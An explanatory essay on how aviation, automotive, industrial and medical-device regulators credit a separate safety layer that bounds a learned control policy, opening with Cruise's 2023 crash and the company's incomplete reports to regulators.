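On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a fallback meant to reduce risk, and dragged her about 20 feet, causing further harm. Cruise later explained in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

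Cruise had video and vehicle data of the whole event. But according to the California DMV's suspension order of 24 October 2023, the video Cruise showed DMV officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped. The DMV also said that Cruise did not mention the car's later movement and that it learned of this from another agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

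The federal documents are clearer about the written reports. In September 2024, Cruise agreed in a consent order to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. That November, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. Employees had known about the dragging before the company submitted its first report.

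Reviewers lacked a complete account of what the recording contained, and a hash chain would not have helped because nobody needed to alter it. Reviewers should therefore choose where the record starts and ends, for instance from a minute before impact until someone switches the vehicle off, and receive a copy they can play without the company's help. An auditor can test a company's reporting in advance by comparing what the company told its regulator about a few past incidents with what the log contains.

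### What aviation reviewers ask for

Much of the European framework for AI in aviation is still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. EASA hopes to extend the framework later to aviation domains beyond those the Act identifies, and it lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected by its AI rulemaking. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, the specifications cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them, but exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

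EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that a second notice would connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), that notice was expected in 2026. EASA's September conference paper lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

The delivery drone probably falls outside NPA 2025-07, because it makes decisions without anyone supervising each one. EASA calls this Level 3, or advanced automation. The concept paper's proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. Issue 03 is proposed guidance, so the operator can use it to prepare for a review but cannot claim to have met a final requirement.

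The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it jointly. Their 2025 presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target date, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

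The first edition will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, so a drone policy that learned from rewards for fast deliveries would not qualify. It will go no higher than design assurance level C, two levels below the most demanding. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

In the meantime, reviewers have objectives but few agreed methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving EASA's objectives. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions. Before paying for the substitution test, the drone operator could use such a discussion to find out whether the reviewer would accept the test as evidence.

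An audit of the layer can help answer only some of EASA's suggested questions, such as what the system must not do and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour. An operator who brings only this audit to the meeting will be unable to explain how developers selected and labelled the training data, or whether the model performs well in conditions missing from that data.

EASA gives the governance layer little explicit credit. Under Issue 02, it will not at first accept learned components with parts at the two most demanding assurance levels. Developers also may not reduce the assurance level of parts inside a learned component. EASA plans to revisit these limits as experience grows. The restriction does not mention monitors, so an applicant could still argue for crediting a monitor outside the learned component. ASTM F3269 does give credit for such monitors.

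Proposed Issue 03 may be more flexible. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog, reports that the proposed issue would allow a reduction of one assurance level if an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. The reduction would be credit for the safety benefit of the whole system, not for having a governance layer. The blog also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would emulate a human supervisor, a role that a governance layer might fill.

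EASA comes closest to the reasoning behind a separate audit when it discusses AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. Its conference paper proposes that a tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. This could apply to an AI tool that suggests which parts to inspect, if mechanics check every part anyway. The drone's layer verifies one property of the policy's output in this way, the height it leads to, but not whether the route is sensible.

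### Cars, factories and medical devices

A separate layer can earn more definite credit under ISO 26262, where safety requirements are rated from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted split assigns ASIL D to one element and only ordinary quality management to the other. A carmaker could therefore assign ASIL D to the layer and treat the learned policy as ordinary software, for that requirement alone. The carmaker must show that one fault cannot defeat both, so it may lose the credit if the policy and the layer share a radar or a processor.

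*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) identifies ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) as the assurance specification for AI in cars. The specification supplements the older standard with an assurance argument for the AI element itself. A monitor can support that argument, but the company has to show how much risk the monitor removes. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment. It does not prescribe an architecture, and the company has to justify any credit it claims.

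For industrial systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. In its most favourable category, Usage Level D, the AI is not part of a safety function and cannot interfere with one, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. A factory robot with a learned policy might qualify if a separate circuit stopped it whenever someone opened the gate. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Its intended successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them and was still in development in 2025.

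The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with retraining more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

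The FDA does not reduce its evidence requirements by a set amount for a safety layer, but a layer could make a plan for retraining the algorithm easier to justify. Suppose a learned algorithm sets the dose of an insulin pump, and a fixed rule limits the total dose over four hours. The manufacturer could use the rule to show that no retrained algorithm can exceed that limit. The rule cannot protect a patient who needs much less than the maximum, so the plan still has to test the accuracy of each new version. Raising the maximum would change the layer, and the reviewer should not accept it as retraining.

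### Whether a strong layer reduces what the policy must prove

Auditors can verify a separate governance layer on its own, which supports requiring less of the policy. Qin and colleagues emphasise, in their work on robots, that engineers can analyse and test such a layer without modifying the agent. If the layer has a known, low miss rate, the policy has a much easier target to meet, which the operator can test in about a thousand simulated hours.

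Requiring full proof for the learned policy would in practice prohibit it, since no method can supply that proof. The requirement might also encourage companies to present weak evidence as if it were strong. On this view, effort is better spent on the governance layer.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, divide authority similarly. Learned models propose actions, an external rule engine checks each consequential one against hard limits, and a validated reference, such as a physics simulation, makes the decision. They reject a model's own confidence as a substitute, because a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen. They claim in the abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". That is too strong, since they acknowledge in the paper that their sources are not one certification regime and include a proposed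 rule, an unfinished standard and research literature. They also work for the company that built the system.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the opposite view. It told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other civil aviation system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. On this view, a governance layer would be an additional safeguard and would not exempt the learning system from those standards.

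The best argument for this position is that a layer protects only against the hazards that its rules and sensors cover. The drone could never exceed 120 m and still come down in a crowded park, because no rule covers requirement R3. In simulations by Qin and colleagues where conditions changed while a robot was working, the unsafe action continued in 22.2% of cases with their layer, compared with 100% without it. A regulator that had relaxed its demands on the policy would have little else to rely on in the 22.2% of cases where the layer failed.

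A discount can also weaken the case for granting it. If a company spends less on the policy, the policy may make more unsafe proposals, giving the layer more chances to miss one.

The two arguments are right about different hazards, so it makes sense to decide the credit separately for each hazard. Where the layer's bound holds for any proposal, as the calculation for the ceiling is meant to, the operator needs no further evidence about the policy for that hazard. Where the layer has a measured miss rate, the operator also has to show how often the policy makes unsafe proposals. For the crowded park, the policy gets no credit until someone builds a rule or takes responsibility for the route. Reducing the assurance level by one for every hazard because the drone "has a safety layer" would give the park the same credit as the ceiling.

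EASA's refusal to reduce assurance levels inside learned components is defensible while experience is limited. Under this policy, however, a company that builds an excellent governance layer may get no more regulatory credit than one that builds a mediocre layer, despite spending more money.
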